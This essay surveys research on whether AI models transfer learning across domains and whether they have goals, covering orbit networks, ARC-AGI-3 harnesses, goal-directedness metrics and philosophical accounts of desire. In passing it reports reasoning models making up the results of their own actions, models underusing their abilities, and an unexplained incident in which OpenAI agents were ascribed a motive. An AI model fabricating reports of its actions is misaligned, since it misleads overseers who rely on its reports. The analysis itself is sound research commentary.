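In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. One cause was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to work out. They therefore gave their own network plain coordinates. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the positions during training, and the network learned to correct for it.

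These changes improved the predictions, but the network didn't represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues made a third change, giving it only the last two positions instead of the last 100.

The reason this helps is easiest to see with an example. In their simulations, the sun's pull at distance *r* accelerates a planet by 1/*r*², and the positions are 0.2 units of time apart. Suppose a planet is circling at a distance of 2. It was at (1.995, −0.141) a moment ago and is now at (2, 0). If nothing pulled on it, it would cover the same distance again and arrive at (2.005, 0.141). But the sun accelerates it inwards by 1/2² = 0.25, which over one step shifts it by about 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so it arrives at (1.995, 0.141). In general, for short steps:

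next ≈ now + (now − before) + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms need only subtraction. To predict well, a network given just two positions must therefore compute the acceleration, which is force divided by mass.

Liu and colleagues looked for the force in the network's activations with linear probes, the simple programs that earlier researchers had used to find the Othello board. When the network's memory held two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (an *R*² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). When it held 100, the fit for the force was about 0.9, but other probes recovered the length and width of the ellipse almost perfectly, at 0.998. The network with the longer memory was in effect doing what Kepler did, fitting a curve to past positions and continuing it. It also made better long-range predictions than the one with the shorter memory, because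 an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors.

So transformers can compute forces, but the training goal doesn't favor this when an ellipse works as well or better. Someone who chose the best network by accuracy alone could end up with the one further from Newtonian mechanics. Whether the length of the memory belongs to the architecture or to the training is debatable, but here it influenced what the network learned more than the network's accuracy would suggest.

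The reply doesn't show that the second network would pass the test that the first one failed. A probe shows that the force can be read from the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses it to learn something else. The network also learned much less than Newton's law. Every planet in these simulations orbits a sun of the same mass, so the network could not learn how the force depends on mass, and its training did not prepare it for a second star. Liu and colleagues also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. Newton had to discover this, and he had evidence from falling bodies and the Moon as well as from the planets. A network trained only on orbits has little opportunity to learn that the law explains more than ellipses.

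### Altered alphabets

Language models raise a different problem, because it is hard to find anything missing from their training data. A debate in 2023 and 2024 about letter-string puzzles shows how researchers have tried to deal with this. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people say *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the one after it. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell used such puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy, which is one of the main ways people carry knowledge from one subject to another.

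In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outdid university students on most of the analogy problems they tested, including letter strings. Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the model relied on its frequent exposure to the ordinary alphabet. They made up new alphabets, some with the letters reordered and some with other symbols, and included them in the questions. Suppose *b* and *u* trade places, so that one stretch of the alphabet runs *s t b v*. If *auc* changes to *aud*, then *stb* should change to *stv*. A solver who uses the familiar order will answer *stc*. People did nearly as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

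Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new problems also required counting along an unfamiliar list, which those models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. They reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved such problems about as well as people. This is a reasonable defence, since looking up a letter's position doesn't test analogy. But people solved the problems without a computer, and Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet.

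Reasoning models can write out an alphabet and count along it, so the difficulty with counting should matter much less for them. Unfamiliar symbols may still make them less accurate. GPT-5.2 did worse on ARC puzzles when symbols replaced the digits, though it still solved most of those in the original collection. By 2026, the more demanding tests had moved to invented systems instead of altered versions of familiar ones.

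### From mathematics to other subjects

Another way to look for transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Developers care about this because they commonly train reasoning models on mathematics and code and would like that training to improve everything else.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had become better at mathematics improved little in other subjects, and some became worse. To find out why, the researchers trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The other made its own attempts, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when its final answer was right. The table gives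 both copies' scores as percentages.

| Test | Before training | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical examination questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar tasks (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

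Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved results in every row. Imitation improved mathematics by almost the same amount but made the model worse at programming and much worse at ordinary conversation. Two models with nearly equal mathematics scores can therefore differ greatly in how training affected their other abilities.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Huan and colleagues measure it with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. Reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. But most of this comes from planning, where the untrained model scored so low that any improvement is a large relative gain. Without that test, the published scores give an index of only about 15. Both methods raised the planning score by more than 50 points,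 which suggests that the untrained model may often have failed to answer in the expected form. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are better evidence of a benefit. The gain was under 3 points in medicine, where mathematical skill presumably helps least.

Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less than imitation did. The word preferences it did change often involved words like "But" and "So", which mark a doubt or a conclusion. The model may therefore have carried over a habit of checking and drawing consequences rather than mathematical knowledge. That habit could have helped a model make better use of the science and programming it had already learned in pretraining. This is a real benefit, though a more modest one than learning mathematics and applying it to chemistry.

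*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found less transfer than Huan did. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on mathematical tests kept out of training, but did little for science or code. As training went on, the 14-billion-weight models became worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. One might have expected mathematics to help, because these puzzles need careful deduction. The models, problems and tests all differed from Huan's, so the two results needn't conflict, but together they make it hard to say that mathematical training improves reasoning in general.

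### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's puzzles, has tried to design tests that developers haven't already prepared for. Its second collection, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same coloured grids with harder rules. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles, although people with no training had solved all the puzzles in the collection. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, designed around the structure of the grids and trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the original evaluation puzzles but about 17% of those in the second collection. Most of its skill didn't carry over to harder puzzles in the same format, which is a smaller change than moving to another subject.

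ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid, has a few possible actions, and must find out without instructions what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median among those who completed each level. At release, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

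Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under another set of conditions. In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. In its notes, it used a shorthand it had devised during play. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several moving parts and then a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another set-up, where it could write and run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, extended it to deal with guards and patrols, and compared the program's predictions with what happened.

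Astra worked out how an unfamiliar world behaved from a little experience and used what it learned to plan, unlike the orbit network, which could predict new orbits but made no sense of forces. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need many more actions than people. It now considers that expectation wrong for the leading models, but not for brute-force methods.

The result still doesn't show a general ability to learn. Each game has a fixed goal and always responds in the same way to the same action, which is true of very little outside games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The score also counts only the experience that a player gains during a game, while Chollet's definition includes what the player brings to it. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, perhaps made to resemble the 25 public ones.

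### The model and what surrounds it

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness around the model. In the standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. In the second, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and a summary replaces the early part of a long session. These are Astra's best scores with each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

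OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in July, though the company had an obvious stake in the result. After each action, the official harness discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

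Some of the resulting comparisons were unfair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The article also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, far more than it scored in the standard harness at full effort.

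The headline goes too far, however. The adapter contains nothing about the games and only lets the model keep what it has worked out. A person who forgot all her reasoning after every move would play badly too. If the adapter were responsible for Astra's score, it should have helped Sol nearly as much. But with similar settings, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra more than 96%. The two models played different games and OpenAI ran Sol's test itself, but it is hard to believe that this explains so large a difference.

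Harnesses can contribute more than memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one with "maximum human intelligence built into" it, which scored 95.3% on the public games in April. Most of the credit for that score belongs to the people who wrote the harness, just as MYCIN's medical knowledge came from its doctors. Other entries from May range from 5.2% to 63.1%, depending on the arrangement. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, says that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. How much credit the model deserves for that score depends on whether the harness only stores and organises what the model finds or also contains its designers' ideas about how such games work. A good check is to use the same harness on games of a kind that its designers had never seen.

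ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it compares all models under the same conditions, and deciding what to write down is arguably part of learning. Astra was uneven at this. In the standard harness it scored 17.5% with a little reasoning and 35.2% with none, perhaps because it didn't write down what it had worked out in its private reasoning. So 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models and for judging how well it copes with an awkward kind of memory. But 99.9% is better evidence of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game, since few people would test a person's ability to learn by interfering with her memory.

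### Telling transfer from coverage

When a language model answers a question about tides correctly, it might be applying what it learned about gravity, or it might have learned about tides directly from the thousands of texts that discuss them. To show transfer, researchers need cases where direct learning would lead to a different answer or no answer.

One way to test whether learning carries over is to change a physical law. Suppose a model learns from simulated orbits that gravity in an imaginary universe weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. It then has to predict how the tides would change if the moon moved twice as far away. Tides depend on the difference between the moon's pull on the near and far sides of a planet, so they would shrink to about an eighth in our universe and about a sixteenth in the imaginary one. A model that answers "an eighth" is recalling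 what it knows about real tides, while one that answers "a sixteenth" and gets other consequences right has carried the new law over from orbits.

Another test is to plant information that exists nowhere else. Vafa and colleagues mention work by Johannes Treutlein and others, who in 2024 trained a language model on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. None of the training examples named the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it, such as what people eat there. This is a small but quite clean case of combining scattered facts and using the result on another subject. The researchers found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts.

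Studies of training on mathematics or code usually lack a proper control. Comparing a trained model with a copy that hasn't had this training doesn't separate the effect of mathematics from that of learning to answer at length and in the right format. Researchers could train a third copy for just as long on a task with the same format but little reasoning, such as looking up facts in a document. If the copy trained on mathematics then did better than the third copy on medical questions, mathematics would be the likely cause. They could also count how many examples each copy needs to learn a new subject. A copy that has already learned something relevant should need fewer, even if all the copies eventually reach the same score.

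People don't always meet such standards. In the early 1980s, Holyoak and Mary Gick asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The students had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. The tumour can be destroyed in the same way, by aiming many weak rays at it from different directions. Most students found this solution once they heard that the story might help, but only a minority found it without the hint. Those who needed the hint had the knowledge but hadn't noticed that it applied. Experiments on machines could just as easily distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to notice that it applies. The three language models that failed to fill in the missing forces might have done much better if the prompt had said that the numbers were forces.

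## Whether a system that pursues a goal has one

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra had to work out what counted as winning. It did this and then planned how to win, so it seems natural to say that it wanted to win. This could mean only that Astra behaved as if it had that goal, changing its moves whenever something got in the way. It could also mean that Astra represented winning and chose moves because it expected them to lead there. Neither requires the ability to ask, as a person can, whether the game is worth winning and to stop playing if it isn't.

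Acting as if one had a goal, representing that goal and judging whether it is worth pursuing are separate abilities. Woodlice end up in damp places because they keep moving in dry air and slow down in damp air. They behave as if they were looking for moisture, though nothing in this mechanism represents a damp place they haven't reached. A car's route planner does represent the destination. It compares roads and finds another way after a wrong turn, but it can't consider whether the trip is a good idea, as the driver can.

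Some writers think little depends on which of these we call wanting. According to The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dismissed the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter between you and your dictionary. The essay objects that whether a machine wants things affects what we should predict. It ties wanting to consciousness, but part of the objection holds without that link. A commuter who takes a certain road out of habit may turn onto it on the day it closes, even though she read about the closure at breakfast, whereas a route planner with the same information will avoid it.

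### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists test for this difference in animals with a method called outcome devaluation. In a 1981 experiment by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused it. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one. The researchers then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

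The rats that had come to dislike the lever's pellet pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain this, because all the rats had been ill. The final test has to take place without the reward, because a rat that still received pellets could learn to stop pressing by tasting them. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this pellet and that this pellet was now bad.

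The result depends on how much training the rats had. In a later experiment by Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as before, because pressing had become a habit. An observer who saw only the training would have had no grounds to think the two groups were pressing for different reasons.

The same test separates two kinds of reinforcement learning program. A model-free program stores a number for each action, say 0.8 for pressing the lever, and adjusts it after each result. A model-based program stores what each action leads to and how good that result is, such as "pressing gives a pellet" and "a pellet is worth 0.8". Suppose both programs learn, away from the lever, that a pellet is now worth −0.5. The model-free program still has 0.8 for pressing, so it will press until bad results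 bring the number down. The model-based program looks up the result, gets −0.5 and stops at once.

Testing a language model is harder because a message such as "the pellets are now bad" may work as an instruction to stop, so the news should concern only the outcome. Suppose an agent that compares prices has found over many rounds that one archive supplies the price list of a company called Smith and another supplies that of a company called Jones. During a different task, it reads that Smith has gone out of business. In the final test, both archives accept requests but return nothing. If the agent stops asking for Smith's prices and keeps asking for Jones's, it has connected the action, the outcome and the outcome's value. Researchers could repeat the test after more and more training to see whether the agent begins to act out of habit, as the rats did.

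Passing would be good evidence that the agent chooses actions for their expected results, but not that it minds how things turn out. Searle could also point out that what a sick rat eats matters to the rat, whereas a program's −0.5 is bad only because a programmer treats low numbers as bad.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

Another approach is to ask how hard a system tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, mention devaluation as a test for people but measure something different in machines. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This is narrower than merely doing well, since a weak system may be trying as hard as it can and a strong one may be slacking. Their formula is:

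GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best average result possible with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

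Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so towers built at random average 16 cm. The other figures in this table are invented.

| | Random | Full use of abilities | Actual result | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that measures well | 16.0 cm | 17.8 cm | 17.2 cm | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 |
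| Model that measures badly | 16.0 cm | 17.0 cm | 17.0 cm | 1.0 / 1.0 = 1.00 |

The model that measures badly builds lower towers but gets the higher score, because it could not have done better.

To find *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In one test, the model only had to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many it took. The researchers recorded its errors, then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task by an agent that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

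Repeating a measurement is well worth the trouble. The noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so after one measurement each, a 9 cm block seems taller than a 10 cm block about 23% of the time. After 16 measurements each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

The researchers used four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- Build the highest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
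- Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible. This requires the model to think of several arrangements, work out their heights and choose the best.
- Work out such an arrangement and build it, although 20% of the model's actions turn into random ones and it sometimes receives an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

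Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement the researchers specified, but were no better than other models when they also had to work out the arrangement.

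The drop does not seem to come from the models losing track in longer texts, since Everitt and colleagues found that text length did not explain it. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", though still not as good as its abilities allowed, and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter.

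A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the model may be pursuing a different one. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing speed efficiently. A high score doesn't show that a model wants anything either, since a short program that measured every block 20 times and stacked the two tallest would score about 1. The study measures diligence at an assigned task, and its results on that are convincing for these models, which date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these were difficult to assess because they often made up the results of their own actions.

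### Goals that nobody assigned

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure whether a system pursues any goal, without first specifying which. They compared two ways its behaviour could arise: someone might pick a goal at random and find a nearly optimal way to achieve it, or pick the behaviour itself at random. The score is the probability of the observed behaviour under the first process divided by its probability under the second. If both processes are equally likely beforehand, and observing the behaviour makes the first 80% likely, the score is 4.

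Xu and Rivera trained a simple program to estimate such scores in small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the behaviour got stuck in one state. High-scoring behaviour tended to avoid this and to reach states from which it could get to many others. They designed the measure to apply regardless of what is inside the system, which limits what it can detect. Adams's rats would presumably have scored highly during training whether they were pressing for the pellet or out of habit.

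Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore both altered the environment and looked inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on a grid with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. Grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model chose worse steps on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

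The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't change a grid's difficulty, and the model did equally well on the new versions, so it was evidently not relying on a rule such as "go right and down". They also put a locked door across the route and a key elsewhere on the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

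When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. Of the steps that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key. Removing the door is roughly equivalent to devaluation, because the key had been useful only for opening it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys mean progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the key attracted the model regardless of its use, much as the lever attracted the rats that had earned 500 pellets. The attraction was fairly weak, though, since the model ignored the useless key in 83% of attempts and reached the goal in almost all of them.

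The altered grids showed what the model would keep aiming for, but not whether its mistakes came from a different goal or from a poor picture of the grid. To find out, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read a map from the model's activations. The maps were right about roughly 70% of the squares. They showed walls unclearly and tended to spread the goal and the model's own position over neighbouring squares. But even on the largest grids, the most likely square for either was on average less than two squares off.

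The researchers then compared the model's steps with the best steps on these imperfect maps. About 58% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal as best it could from a slightly wrong idea of where things were, so the mistakes don't show that it lacked the goal.

This is suggestive, but some of the matches could be luck. On an open grid, two of the four possible steps usually bring the model closer to the goal, so a random step has a good chance of being correct on a map that is slightly off. The real grid also predicted the model's steps better than the maps did, since about 87% of the steps were correct on the grid and 82.5% on the maps. The maps did better than the grid once the researchers accepted any step that suited one of several likely positions, but this also made the test easier to pass.

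Other probes tested for plans. A probe could predict the model's next step 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterward. Over the same period, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Predictions of the next five steps in a row were best before the reasoning, at 7.3%, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The model seems to start with a rough picture of the grid and a vague plan, and to end with a definite next step.

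The remaining question is whether the model uses these representations. With Othello-GPT, researchers changed the model's moves in predictable ways by editing its internal board. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by copying activations from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only if they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either for the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it is little evidence that any particular representation of the goal guides the model. The model behaves like a system with a goal, and the probes found information about the goal's location, but nobody has yet shown that this information produces the behaviour.

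### A party planner and a chatbot

Even if that link were established, philosophers would disagree about whether the model had a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that on most theories of desire, some existing systems have desires. These systems are language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file of English sentences about its past, goals and observations. A language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

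One resident's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round inviting everyone in town, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini check this behaviour against several theories:

- On what some philosophers call the standard theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner had such a disposition.
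- On Dennett's theory, it is enough that the desire makes good sense of the behaviour. Without the party, the conversations would have little in common.
- Fodor's theory requires an internal state that is about the party and causes the behaviour. The sentence in the file seems to do both, so these agents have a "language of thought", and it is English.
- Some theories say that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. If the agent can't feel pleasure, it has no desires on these theories.
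- Another view defines desire by the role it plays in the best scientific theory of the human mind. An agent built so differently from us may not qualify.

The first three theories are popular, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that we could learn that visiting aliens had desires without knowing whether they were conscious. This is a good reason not to make pleasure a requirement for desire. But they apply Fodor's theory too quickly. The sentence about the party certainly means something about a party to anyone who reads English, but the agent's use of English doesn't answer Searle's question of whether it means that to the agent.

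The sentence might also work more like a stage direction than a desire. An actor playing a keen host will also invite people and ask what they enjoy. One could test this by letting the agent learn, without any new instruction, that everyone in town dreads the party. A host who wanted people to enjoy themselves would change the plan or drop it. An agent that kept sending invitations might want only to hold a party, or might be following a script.

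Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and being attracted to it. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he doesn't want to hear anything. The man has a disposition, but it would be odd to say that the radios appeal to him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be attracted to an action when it chooses the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, rather than from habit or compulsion. If so, devaluation would be a test of attraction. This criterion seems too broad, though, because a route planner also works out how to reach its destination, and nobody thinks that the destination appeals to it.

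Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts Dennett's theory to give chatbots the benefit of the doubt, and still finds that they have only one basic desire. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then answered correctly that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to see where he married should go there. Nobody could have predicted these answers without ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By this standard, it has millions of beliefs.

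People inform, advise or warn one another because they have needs that they can't meet alone. Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs, so there is no reason to say that it wants to inform or advise anyone. He proposes that it wants only to play what he calls the chat game, much as a chess computer wants to play chess, though not for fun or to pass the time. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to give replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. On this view, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because that was a good move at that point in the game.

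Frankish would not say the same about people, because they do many things besides talk, and their other actions fit a wider set of desires. For example, someone who tells you that your hat is on fire will usually also reach for water. He also doesn't think it is useful to say that a chatbot wants to predict the next word, because nobody could use that description to predict its answers without knowing a vast amount about word sequences.

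His account fits a chatbot that only exchanges text, but it fits a coding agent much less well because the agent does more than talk. If what people do besides talking justifies attributing a wider range of desires to them, the same should hold for an agent. The argument from needs can't rule this out, because he already allows that a chess computer wants to play chess without needing to.

Even a chatbot's behaviour could provide evidence that it isn't just playing the chat game. Suppose a model answers a question clearly and correctly, and the user thanks it but later mentions a plan that shows he misunderstood. A player of the chat game would correct him only if this counted as a good reply to his latest message. A system that wanted him to know the truth would also have checked earlier whether he understood, and would return to the subject even after the conversation had moved on. But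 people do these things too, so a model trained on their conversations may treat them as good moves. Frankish could then describe any helpful behaviour as part of the game, and his claim would no longer predict anything that its rivals don't.

### Preferences that change with the wording

One can also ask a model what it wants, but its answer may depend on how one asks. If a model chooses tea when the question mentions tea first and coffee when it mentions coffee first, it has a tendency to choose the first option and no preference between the drinks. Goldstein and Levinstein worried about this instability.

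In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* that large models have surprisingly stable preferences. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and put each pair in both orders, so that a model which always chose the first option would come out as indifferent. They then looked for a set of numbers that could account for the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average value *μ*ₓ and a spread *σ*ₓ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

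*P* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If tea has a value of 1, coffee has a value of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the result is Φ(1), so the model should choose tea about 84% of the time. No values and variances can fit someone who usually prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models' choices fitted the formula better and contained fewer such cycles.

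In the same year, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell came close to the opposite conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They examined surveys meant to reveal a model's cultural values and found that small changes in question format often changed the answers. They also retested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued people's lives differently depending on their country. The original questions had required the model to choose. When they let it answer that it had no preference, the apparent ranking largely disappeared.

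These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who has to choose between two identical coins may always take the one on the left, even though she doesn't care which she gets. A model's consistent choices could likewise reflect a slight leaning that affects what it picks only when no other consideration does. But developers train models to say that all lives are equal, so the neutral answer may be a learned phrase rather than the model's real preference, if it has one.

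Wording also affects people's choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose a programme that would certainly save 200 out of 600 lives over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. We should conclude only that many people had no settled preference between the sure result and the gamble. They still had preferences about human life, since all of them would presumably have chosen to save all 600 people if they could.

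The same standard seems right for machines. If a system's choice reverses when only the wording changes, it isn't evidence of a preference between those options, but the system may have other preferences that stay the same. A system's behavior is usually better evidence than its statements, particularly if it has to give something up. GPT-OSS-20B still aimed for the goal square when the grid was reflected or rotated, and a useless key distracted it only occasionally. This aim was modest, temporary and supplied by a prompt, but it was steadier than many models' statements about what they value.

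### What a motive rests on

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ascribed a motive to OpenAI's agents in its report on the Hugging Face incident. Such claims can rest on quite different kinds of evidence. A follower of Dennett would accept the claim if the motive explained the agents' behaviour better than other motives and would have helped someone predict that behaviour. Historians and detectives usually reason this way, and there is nothing wrong with it as long as they take the other motives seriously.

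Investigators of language models may also be able to read what the models wrote to themselves as they worked, a kind of record that human suspects rarely leave. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and a model trained on thousands of stories about people with plans may produce a motive because such stories usually include one. The record is more convincing if investigators can use it to predict later actions they wouldn't otherwise have expected.

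List's stricter condition for saying that an agent controls what it does is that its beliefs and desires must have made the difference. Without the desire, the agent would have acted otherwise. An account of a single incident can make this plausible but can't test it. Experimenters could test it by running the agents again in a safe copy of the original conditions and giving them at the start whatever they supposedly wanted. Psychologists also use this version of devaluation when they let a rat eat its fill before returning it to the lever. Agents that acted for the sake of that outcome should no longer take the steps that led to it. If they do the same things as before, they were acting from habit or for some other reason.

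### Whether reason can judge ends

An agent that passed all these tests would reason about how to get what it wanted, but it might never ask whether it ought to want it. In an essay for Aeon in October 2026, the philosopher Sasha Mudd argues that such an agent lacks an important part of reason. She heard a computer scientist tell an audience that intelligence is optimising and getting better at it through experience, and that language models do both. She thinks this view revives one side of an old dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant.

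Hume wrote in 1739 that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought we can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but that reason can't by itself make us want anything. Science and Culture quotes Mudd's essay at length, including its account of Kant's reply. On that account, we also use reason to judge whether an end is worthy of us, whether we can justify it, and whether in pursuing it we treat other people as persons or merely as tools. A rational being can imagine something that doesn't yet exist, such as a repaired friendship or a better law, and act to bring it about.

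In an earlier column for Prospect, Mudd also warned against a "merely instrumental view of intelligence" that leaves out the value of learning. In the Aeon essay, she worries that people who get used to machines that predict and serve their wishes will lose the habit of asking which goals are worth pursuing. This may well be true, but it is a reason to be careful with the machines and doesn't show what they can or can't do.

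A chess program examines positions that have never occurred in any game and acts to bring one of them about, so imagining a future that has never existed doesn't distinguish people from machines either. But the program can't decide that winning is a poor aim when its opponent is a discouraged child. Legg and Hutter's ideal agent can't judge its goal either, because by definition that goal is always to collect the reward. If judging goals is part of reason, an agent with the highest possible score on their scale could still lack part of reason.

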